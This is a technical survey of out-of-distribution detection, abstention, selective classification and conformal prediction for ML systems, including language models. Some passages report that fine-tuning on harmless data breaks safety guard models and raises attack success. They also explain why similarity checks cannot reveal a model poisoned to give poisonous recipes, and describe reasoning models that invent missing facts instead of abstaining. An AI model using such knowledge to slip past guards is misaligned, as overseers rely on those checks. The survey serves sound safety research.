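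Distance scores, like density, can rate foreign inputs as more normal than familiar ones. Suppose the familiar examples lie at −2 and 2, and the foreign ones all lie at 1. The foreign group's mean differs from the familiar mean of 0, yet each foreign example is closer to 0 than any familiar one. Saghir found this pattern in hateful tweets, which formed a tighter group than the harmless ones. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so it ranked the hateful tweets as slightly more normal. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they contained useful information that distance from the centre didn't capture.

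## When do domain checks fail?

Different domain scores may fail for the same reason. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a confidence score measures whether a classifier is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and a distance score measures whether an input has an unusual representation. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, although such inputs often produce low confidence or unusual representations.

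A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a picture of an airplane as a cat if the airplane has a feature the network uses to identify cats, perhaps a pointed shape like a cat's ear. A person can easily tell that the airplane is neither animal, but the features that show this don't help separate cats from dogs, so the network may never have learned them in training.

The researchers produced similar failures on purpose. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Another network, trained to tell cars from trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

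### How much of the error is irreducible?

To estimate how much error no distance score could remove, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of an ImageNet model. It learned from labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images, whereas an ordinary detector has no foreign examples to learn from. The oracle still couldn't fully separate the two kinds in held-out images, and the researchers call the shortfall, 1 − AUROC, irreducible error. That name is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better.

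Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of foreign image. When the researchers used foreign examples to choose which directions in the feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what foreign inputs to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

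Confidence scores failed on both familiar and foreign images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also often gave confident labels to striped textures, which are foreign to ImageNet.

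The problem also occurs with text. A BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of those pairs, four confidence-type scores failed to flag as unfamiliar at least 95% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

### Larger models and outlier training

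Larger models were better at detecting foreign images. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of such images, the confidence score missed 83% with a small network (ResNet-18) and 56% with a very large one (ViT-G/14) pretrained on internet-scale data. Larger models learn more features, and some of these happen to distinguish foreign images. But training doesn't specifically reward such features, and the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest model. Some other models improved sharply because their pretraining data included the collection from which the "foreign" images came.

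Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a chosen set of foreign images:

L = L_familiar + αL_outliers

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by α, is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier. In a test on CIFAR-10, training with this loss improved detection on most foreign datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or restyled pictures of familiar objects, which the classifier should have handled.

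Adding an "anything else" class had a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in this class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The paper also criticises methods that measure uncertainty about the model's weights, for example by comparing several trained copies. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and in one experiment detection got worse. But that experiment trained only a linear layer on fixed features, and enough data can determine such a layer almost completely. Familiar data don't fully determine a whole network, so separately trained copies can still give different outputs on foreign inputs, however much familiar data they are trained on. I think this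 makes the objection weaker for groups of whole networks.

### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not be the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, foreign inputs come from one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, a number is less likely the farther it is from 0, and using that distance to detect foreign inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating larger numbers as more foreign gives 0.921. But if the foreign mean were −2, the second rule would give 0.079, and a developer can't tell from the familiar data which case applies.

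Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, study when this problem is solvable. A learner receives a sample S of n familiar examples and returns a rule A(S) for classifying familiar inputs and rejecting foreign ones. Detection is learnable if some learner satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

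for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. R is the expected loss on a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs, and inf R(h) is the lowest loss that any available rule h can achieve.

By their first impossibility theorem, detection isn't learnable if every combination of in-domain and out-of-domain distributions is possible, because the two may overlap. Suppose "What is 15% of 80?" makes up 10% of pupils' questions to a mathematics tutor and 10% of questions from diners working out tips, whom the tutor should turn away. If diners ask a share α of all questions, accepting this question is wrong for 0.1α of all questions, and rejecting it is wrong for 0.1(1 − α). The better choice depends on α, which can't be estimated from the pupils' questions alone.

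Detection can be impossible even when the distributions don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), if at least one rule rejects each input and the number of inputs a rule can accept is unlimited. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to rules of any flexibility, and to learners that can draw any number of examples before stopping.

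For example, a learner might be given a sample of a thousand different numbers between 0 and 1. The familiar distribution might cover the whole interval, or it might consist of a trillion separate points with foreign numbers in the gaps between them. The sample would look much the same either way, but the learner should accept most new numbers in the interval in the first case and reject most of the foreign ones in the second. A larger sample wouldn't be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the number of separate points could be larger too.

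The two papers also identify conditions that make detection learnable:

- The set of possible inputs is finite and the familiar and foreign distributions don't overlap. For detectors based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that finiteness is both necessary and sufficient in this setting. Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, but it is far too large for this to help in practice.
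- Only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, the inputs are bounded, and for each familiar distribution a single rule is nearly optimal both on it and on every foreign distribution that might accompany it.
- Foreign inputs are always more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. The learner can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows.
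- The distributions don't overlap, and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the familiar or the foreign inputs can change.

The rule based on τ is a nearest-neighbour check, so the theory supports such checks where a gap exists. Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained RoBERTa leaves a gap between texts from different sources, but not between different categories of news. A developer can't confirm the gap from familiar examples alone. Garov and Chaudhuri also need a limit on how widely the familiar inputs are spread to say in advance how many examples are enough. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect any one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

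### Looking for errors instead

Perhaps a check doesn't need to recognise foreign inputs at all. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that its real job is to catch wrong outputs, and that developers use foreignness only as a substitute. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 images in steps lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the images become out-of-distribution. But a detector that rejected every image at the first step, where accuracy was 80.4%, would discard about four right answers for each wrong one it stopped.

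This is a strong reply to some of the criticism above. The caption-based sentence pairs use the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may have classified many of them correctly, and there would be no reason to reject those. But the reply doesn't justify relying on confidence scores in the airplane example, because a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" is certain to be wrong.

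Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of dataset and network. They found that good results at detecting foreign images can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best results on this task isn't always the best at catching errors.

In work on automated aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks on operating conditions, such as weather, from checks for unfamiliar data and checks for model errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes examining the network's internal features directly. An image can look valid and produce a confident estimate even when the features the network normally relies on are absent. In that case, the system should discard the estimate.

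### Familiar inputs with bad outputs

A domain check can let a bad output through because it misclassifies a foreign input as familiar, or because the input is familiar and the model handles it badly. Better scores can reduce the number of foreign inputs that pass, though people may disguise harmful inputs to look familiar. Recognising foreign inputs more reliably will not stop bad outputs on familiar ones, such as MetaMath-7B's wrong answers to GSM8K problems.

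Similarity checks can't reveal bad training data either. Two models could be fine-tuned on the same recipe requests, one with safe answers and the other with the poisonous fish recipes from the work on conditional misalignment. A check that uses a fixed pretrained network to compare new requests with the training requests would give each request the same score for both models, so no threshold could accept a fish request for the safe model and reject it for the poisoned one. Scoring the answer with a likelihood ratio may not help, because fine-tuning makes poisonous recipes more probable under the poisoned model, so they look familiar.

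Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how well scores detect foreign images and, separately, how well they detect errors on familiar ones. The table gives average AUROCs across 56 ImageNet classifiers. The GRAM score is based on statistics of a network's activations at several layers.

| Score | Foreign vs correctly classified | Foreign vs misclassified | Misclassified vs correctly classified |
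|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM detected foreign images well but was no better than guessing at finding the classifier's errors. Confidence was much better at finding errors, but it often failed to distinguish misclassified familiar images from foreign ones. This does little harm if the system should reject both.

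### Guards have domains too

A developer can also train a separate guard model to recognise harmful requests or answers. But the guard can itself fail outside its training data, as the Llama Guard models did when Wen and colleagues tested them on website rules. Further fine-tuning can also damage a guard's performance on the inputs it was built for.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They also tried adding a penalty for changes in the activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each guard refused.

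| Guard model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The fall from 85% to 0% is alarming, but there are reasons for caution. The test used only 20 prompts and counted refusals by searching for keywords. LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning, probably because it is designed to output a safety label instead of a refusal, and its refusal rate rose afterwards. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's activations no longer differed between harmful and harmless prompts, so this training run may simply have broken the model. Alpaca also teaches models to answer instructions rather than classify them, so fine-tuning a guard on labelled examples might do less damage.

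A larger test of WildGuard gives more convincing evidence. Across four collections of harmful prompts, the rate of successful attacks, as judged by LlamaGuard-3, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. With the penalty, the rate after fine-tuning was 3.6%. The damage is avoidable, at least for this guard, but a developer who assumes that harmless data can't weaken a guard may not test for it.

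Another model could check the guard's decisions, but it would also have a domain. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, October 2026) tested models that predict whether a guard's decision is correct. It held out each of 13 safety datasets in turn and used the other 12 to train or instruct the predictor. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples. All figures except those in the last column are percentages averaged over the held-out datasets.

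| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Harmful inputs missed | Predictor's accuracy | Datasets where the predictor helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58 | 59 | 82.5 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68 | 46 | 78.9 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69 | 49 | 82.7 | 9 of 13 |

The guard's accuracy is the right baseline, because a predictor that always predicted that the guard was right would be correct exactly that often. GPT-5.4 beat this baseline on average for all three guards, but for Qwen3Guard it beat it on fewer than half the datasets. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than the guards, so part of the gain may come from judging the inputs itself.

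Smaller predictors transferred less well. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters was less accurate than the baseline for two of the three guards. The predictors that output probabilities were badly calibrated on new datasets, with average gaps of at least 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Their scores were still useful for ranking decisions, with a best AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78 for each guard, so an operator could use them to choose which decisions to send to a stronger check. But the average probability would be an unreliable estimate of the guard's accuracy in production.

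### Weaknesses in detection benchmarks

Benchmarks can make these problems hard to notice. Many pair a familiar dataset with one from a visibly different source. On one such pair, online discussion posts and film reviews, the best scores were nearly perfect. Krumpl and colleagues tested foreign images ranging from similar photographs to handwritten digits, and the category of foreign images explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. Adding easy test sets can therefore raise a detector's average score without improving its performance on difficult cases.

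A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at a particular threshold, and operators have to set the threshold before they know what foreign inputs will arrive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show this with ODIN, a confidence-based detector, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the percentage of foreign images ODIN missed, first with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, then with one that was chosen using a separate foreign dataset (CIFAR-100) and wrongly flagged 19.6%.

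| Foreign images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (various objects) | 0.991 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9 | 17.0 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector missed half of the house numbers despite a respectable AUROC of 0.899. A second detector, SNGP, missed 5.0% of the house numbers at the same false-alarm rate but 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet, so the better choice depends on which images the model receives.

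Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that rewards detectors for keeping the scores of familiar and foreign inputs far apart, since the exact threshold then matters less. But the measure depends on the scale of the scores, so squaring every score, for example, can change it without changing how the detector ranks any two inputs. They also recommend reporting errors at one threshold for all foreign datasets, which seems more useful to me.

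The ranking of detectors also depends on how developers trained the model. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their 56 classifiers, which shared an architecture and ImageNet training data but differed in training method. The particular combination of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE, a method that adjusts activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between classifiers. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on classifiers trained with the standard method, which researchers had probably used when developing the detectors.

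Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard model (76.2%), but declined slightly above that. Some training methods that improve accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also narrow the range of the network's outputs, which makes familiar and foreign images harder to separate. Scores based on distances or activation statistics were usually more stable.

The main study covers only one type of image classifier, so its rankings may not hold for language models. Fine-tuning also changes a model's internal representations, as Uppaal and colleagues found with RoBERTa. Developers should therefore test a domain check on the exact model they will use it with, and repeat the test whenever that model changes.

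## When should a system abstain, and what can abstention guarantee?

A domain check needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong action costs 10, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs 1, perhaps because a person then has to spend a few minutes on the case. If the chance of error on an input is p, acting costs 10p on average. Acting is cheaper than abstaining when

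10p < 1, or p < 0.1

The system should therefore act if the chance of error is below 10% and abstain if it is higher. In general, the threshold is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the option to reject in character recognition in the 1950s. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of abstaining to differ between inputs. For example, it may be higher at night, when it is harder to find a person.

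*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimated chance of error only has to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true one. If the true chance is 7%, an estimate of 2% leads to the same decision unless the threshold lies between them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore a little too strict when it objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which it says is impossible in practice.

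Outside the domain, estimates can be much further off than that. If a model's confidence implies a 2% chance of error on questions it gets wrong 60% of the time, it will answer them under Chow's rule, with an average loss of 6 instead of the 1 it would incur by abstaining. A developer can compare confidence with accuracy on held-out examples, but those examples usually come from inside the domain.

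Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that even perfect estimates on familiar inputs aren't enough to decide when to abstain. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown two blurry pictures. Pictures like the first are cats 81% of the time, dogs 9% and airplanes 10%. Pictures like the second are cats 9% of the time, dogs 1% and airplanes 90%. Cats outnumber dogs nine to one in both cases, so an ideal cat-and-dog classifier is 90% confident in "cat" for both. That answer is wrong 19% of the time for the first kind of picture and 91% for the second, but no confidence threshold can separate them.

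The best rule, according to Narasimhan and colleagues, is to reject an input x if

a(1 − max p_in(y|x)) + b p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

The first term is the chance of error if x is familiar, weighted by a. The second is the ratio of foreign to familiar density at x, weighted by b. The weights a, b and c reflect how serious it is to misclassify a familiar input, accept a foreign one and reject a familiar one, and how common foreign inputs are. With b = 0, this is Chow's rule. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, an input with 98% confidence passes if the density ratio is 0.05 (0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03) but not if it is 0.5 (0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21).

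The foreign density is unknown, as it is in the likelihood-ratio test. One of the paper's two methods uses an ordinary OOD score in its place, and the other estimates the ratio from a sample that mixes familiar and foreign inputs.

### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are foreign, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 47.5 foreign requests and 47.5 of the 950 familiar ones, so half of its 95 flags are false. It also misses two or three foreign requests.

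Abstaining at every alarm can still be worthwhile. If the system answers familiar requests correctly and foreign ones wrongly, and the penalties are the same as before, this policy has a total penalty of 120, with 95 from abstentions and 25 from missed foreign requests. Answering everything has a penalty of 500.

If only 5 of the 1,000 requests are foreign, the same detector raises about 54 alarms, and 91% of them are false. Abstaining at every alarm gives a total loss of about 57, compared with 50 for answering everything. Chow's rule also favours answering, because a flagged request has only an 8.7% chance of being foreign, below the 10% threshold. With these losses and error rates, abstaining at alarms reduces the total loss only if at least six requests in 1,000 are foreign. An operator can't learn the share of foreign requests from the training data and has to estimate it by checking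 real requests.

### Selective classification

Costs can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot, where it is difficult to say what a needless disengagement costs relative to an error. They let the developer choose a tolerable error rate instead. A selective classifier consists of a classifier f and a rule g, with g(x) = 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe it:

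- Coverage is E[g(x)], the share of inputs it answers.
- Selective risk is E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)], the error rate on the inputs it answers.

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. To choose a threshold with a guarantee, Geifman and El-Yaniv rank a labelled sample by confidence and try about log₂ m thresholds, where m is the sample size. For each threshold, they count the errors among the accepted examples and compute an upper limit on the true error rate from the binomial distribution. The resulting classifier satisfies

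Pr(selective risk > r*) < δ

where r* is the tolerable error rate and δ is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.1%, certifying an error rate of 1% takes at least 943 accepted examples, and that is if the classifier gets all of them right.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.1%. All figures are percentages.

| Tolerable error | Images answered | Error on answered test images |
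|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 84.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 78.6 | 0.9 |

Gaining the last few points of accuracy requires abstaining much more often. Lowering the error limit from 5% to 1% raises the share of images on which the system abstains from about 4% to about 20%.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and all future inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Without that, the errors in the sample give no information about future errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are foreign and the classifier confidently mislabels half of them. At the 1% setting, it answers about 747 familiar images with 7 errors and 25 foreign ones with 25 errors. Its error rate is then 4.1%, above the certified limit of 1%. According to *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024), most earlier methods consider only the case without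 a shift.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. To see how it works, suppose a model sorts customer messages by topic, and the developer wants the set to include the right topic 90% of the time:

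1. Take 19 labelled messages that the model didn't train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Score each message as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right topic, so a high score means a bad prediction.
3. Find the 18th smallest score. In general, this is number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ out of n, where α is the permitted miss rate. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new message, include every topic with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives "refund" 0.60, "delivery" 0.35 and "complaint" 0.05, the set is {refund, delivery}.

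The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(right answer is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large, useless sets. (The upper limit also requires a rule for breaking ties.) If the new message comes from the same distribution as the 19 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 messages is equally probable, but a message from another domain breaks this condition.

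*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to abstain. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each input, and these sets can be built to include the correct answer 90% of the time on average. A natural rule is to act only when the set contains exactly one answer, but a system that follows it can be wrong in more than 10% of the cases where it acts, because the 90% is an average over all inputs, including those with larger sets. If half the sets contain one answer and all the misses fall among them, the system is wrong in 20% of the cases where it acts.

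Under a limited shift, the guarantee weakens gradually. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage, which here means the chance that the set contains the right answer, is at least

1 − α − ρ

The quantity ρ is the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new one, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 5% of new inputs come from a different distribution and the rest from the calibration distribution, ρ is at most 5% and coverage is at least 85%. But if the two distributions don't overlap, ρ is 1 and the bound is below zero. *C-GRPO* (2026) extends the bound to a language model trained and calibrated on GSM8K. Coverage on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed well above the bound, but this is not very reassuring when the shift is severe and the bound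 is low.

One remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) supplied the theory for weighting calibration data, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it using the distance between embeddings. The method needs some calibration examples that behave like the new input, so it helps most with mild shifts.

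The assumption can fail even when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four sets of multiple-choice and classification questions, with a target coverage of 90%. Mean coverage was 90.2% when the researchers calibrated and tested a model under the same inference settings. It fell to 63.9% when the settings differed, and to 50.8% in the worst case. Changing the inference settings or fine-tuning the model changes the scores, so a developer should recalibrate after either.

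### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

All these guarantees depend on new data resembling old data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped that condition. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from any distribution Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. The method, called Rejectron, works as follows:

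1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the other classifiers of the same type, look for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject all inputs where they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, and it agrees with h on the training data. If the system accepted inputs that h gets wrong, and these made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the search would find a classifier that disagrees with h on at least that many, so the method couldn't have stopped. The method always accepts training examples, so it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

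With probability at least 1 − δ, two bounds hold together:

- At most 2ε* of inputs from Q are both accepted and misclassified.
- At most ε* of inputs from P are rejected.

Here ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n, and d is the VC dimension of the type of classifier. This is a remarkable result, because Q can be anything. But it has several costs:

- The learner needs the test inputs before it decides which to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, since someone could find a single error and repeat it thousands of times. Only the test set reveals the repetition.
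- The bounds shrink slowly. For a linear classifier with nine features (d = 10), a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples give ε* of about 3.4% with δ = 5%, so the limit on errors is 6.8%. Without a shift, the usual bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, not its square root.
- Nothing limits rejections on Q in absolute terms. They are at most the rejections on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so the system may refuse everything if the two don't overlap.
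- The correct labels must follow the same rule in both places, so the guarantee doesn't cover label shift.
- The classifier type must include a perfect rule. If the best available rule is wrong 2% of the time on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that test errors and training rejections are both below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters, then added to the test set either capitals or, as a deliberate attack, thousands of near-copies of a few misclassified letters. With a suitable threshold, this version kept both errors and rejections low. SelectiveNet, an existing method that doesn't use test inputs, also did well on the set with capitals, with 0.8% errors among the letters it answered, but it got all the copied letters wrong. Using unlabelled test inputs therefore made the biggest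 difference against the attack.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed price for abstaining. Their method considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses abstentions to minimise the worst cost that any of them could imply. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs α, the average cost is at most

α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

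TV is the total variation distance. For the same linear classifier and a million examples, with α = 0.1 and 10% of the test inputs in a region the training data never reached, the bound is 0.01 for abstentions and about 0.0004 for errors. The bound shrinks much faster with n because it doesn't separately limit rejections on P.

### Rejecting a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a coarser kind of abstention, in which the learner either accepts the whole test set and returns a classifier with a certified error rate, or rejects the whole set. It must accept with high probability if the test and training inputs have the same distribution.

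One of their methods compares the training and test data by the averages of the inputs, of their products in pairs, and so on up to some degree. If these averages differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on both datasets. Two polynomials that are close on the training data are therefore close on the test data too. The method is efficient for linear classifiers, decision trees and several other types, but only if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one.

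That restriction matters because, if the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Researchers believe that rejecting single inputs takes impractically long even for linear classifiers. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) puts the time at roughly the exponential of the square root of the number of features. The 2026 paper also shows that efficient learning of linear classifiers becomes possible again if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

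When no available rule is perfect, the guarantees also include λ, the lowest combined source and target error from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes another term, the lowest training error that any available rule achieves. If that error is 5% and there is no shift, removing the term lowers the guaranteed limit on error from 15% to 10%. Computing the limit still requires test labels because λ remains.

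These theorems cover classifiers with two possible labels, and their bounds are useful only if d is small relative to n. The VC dimension of a network with seven billion parameters is so large that, for a model like MetaMath with 395,000 training examples, the formula for ε* gives a limit far above 100%. The ideas may still help an operator who collects unlabelled requests. The operator can train a simple classifier to tell these requests from the fine-tuning data, much as Goldwasser and colleagues did with letters, and inspect the requests it separates out.

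### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can also abstain by saying it can't answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lists three reasons to abstain: the question has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would be harmful. Most tests concern questions that have no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, an answer nobody knows, or an answer that may have changed since the model was trained. The researchers also removed the background from GSM8K problems, leaving only the final question. They mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

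Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were fine-tuned from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention recall stayed the same on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable problems. The models often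 invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

A likely cause is that the training rewards correct answers and includes few questions where "I can't tell" is correct. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that rewards determine whether a model guesses or abstains on unfamiliar questions. It also fits the results for Tülu 3, a series of models with published checkpoints, where supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention but the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. If so, better training may improve abstention without giving the models new knowledge.

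A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, and researchers have since tried training as well. *EARS* (2026) describes several later efforts. RefusalBench alters answerable questions in controlled ways to make them uncertain. On ConfuseBench, models had trouble identifying why a question was uncertain. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning to reward both abstaining and asking for the missing information.

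Small models can still be very reluctant to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Phi-4-mini abstained on at most 1% of medical questions, although it answered only 33% to 41% correctly. With the penalties above, Chow's rule would have it answer only if it could identify questions that it got right at least 90% of the time.

The evidence on the largest models is old. AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1, and its scores may not predict well how the much stronger models of late 2026 behave. *Twin Worlds* (2026) states that even large models often fail to abstain, but it bases this claim partly on AbstentionBench.

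These tests also don't measure domain checks directly. A GSM8K problem with its numbers missing is close to MetaMath's domain but has no answer, while the nuclear question is easy to answer but outside the domain. A model could be good at recognising one kind of question and bad at recognising the other.

### What should follow an abstention?

For a chatbot, a refusal is often enough, because the user can look elsewhere. Kalai and Kanade suggest passing the input to a more expensive model or to a person. A person needs time and enough information to decide. Someone who receives 95 alarms, half of them false, may start dismissing them. Cohen and colleagues' help-seeking imitator also needs a person to be available.

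A moving machine has no neutral option, since doing nothing is also an action. Makers of automated vehicles therefore specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as mapped city streets below a certain speed, in daylight and without snow. Like the applicability domain of a QSAR, it is a written specification, and the vehicle can check much of it with maps, clocks and weather data. It can't list every situation the vehicle might meet, though. A mattress on a mapped street on a sunny day is within these conditions but may be unlike anything in the training data, so the vehicle also needs to check its inputs.

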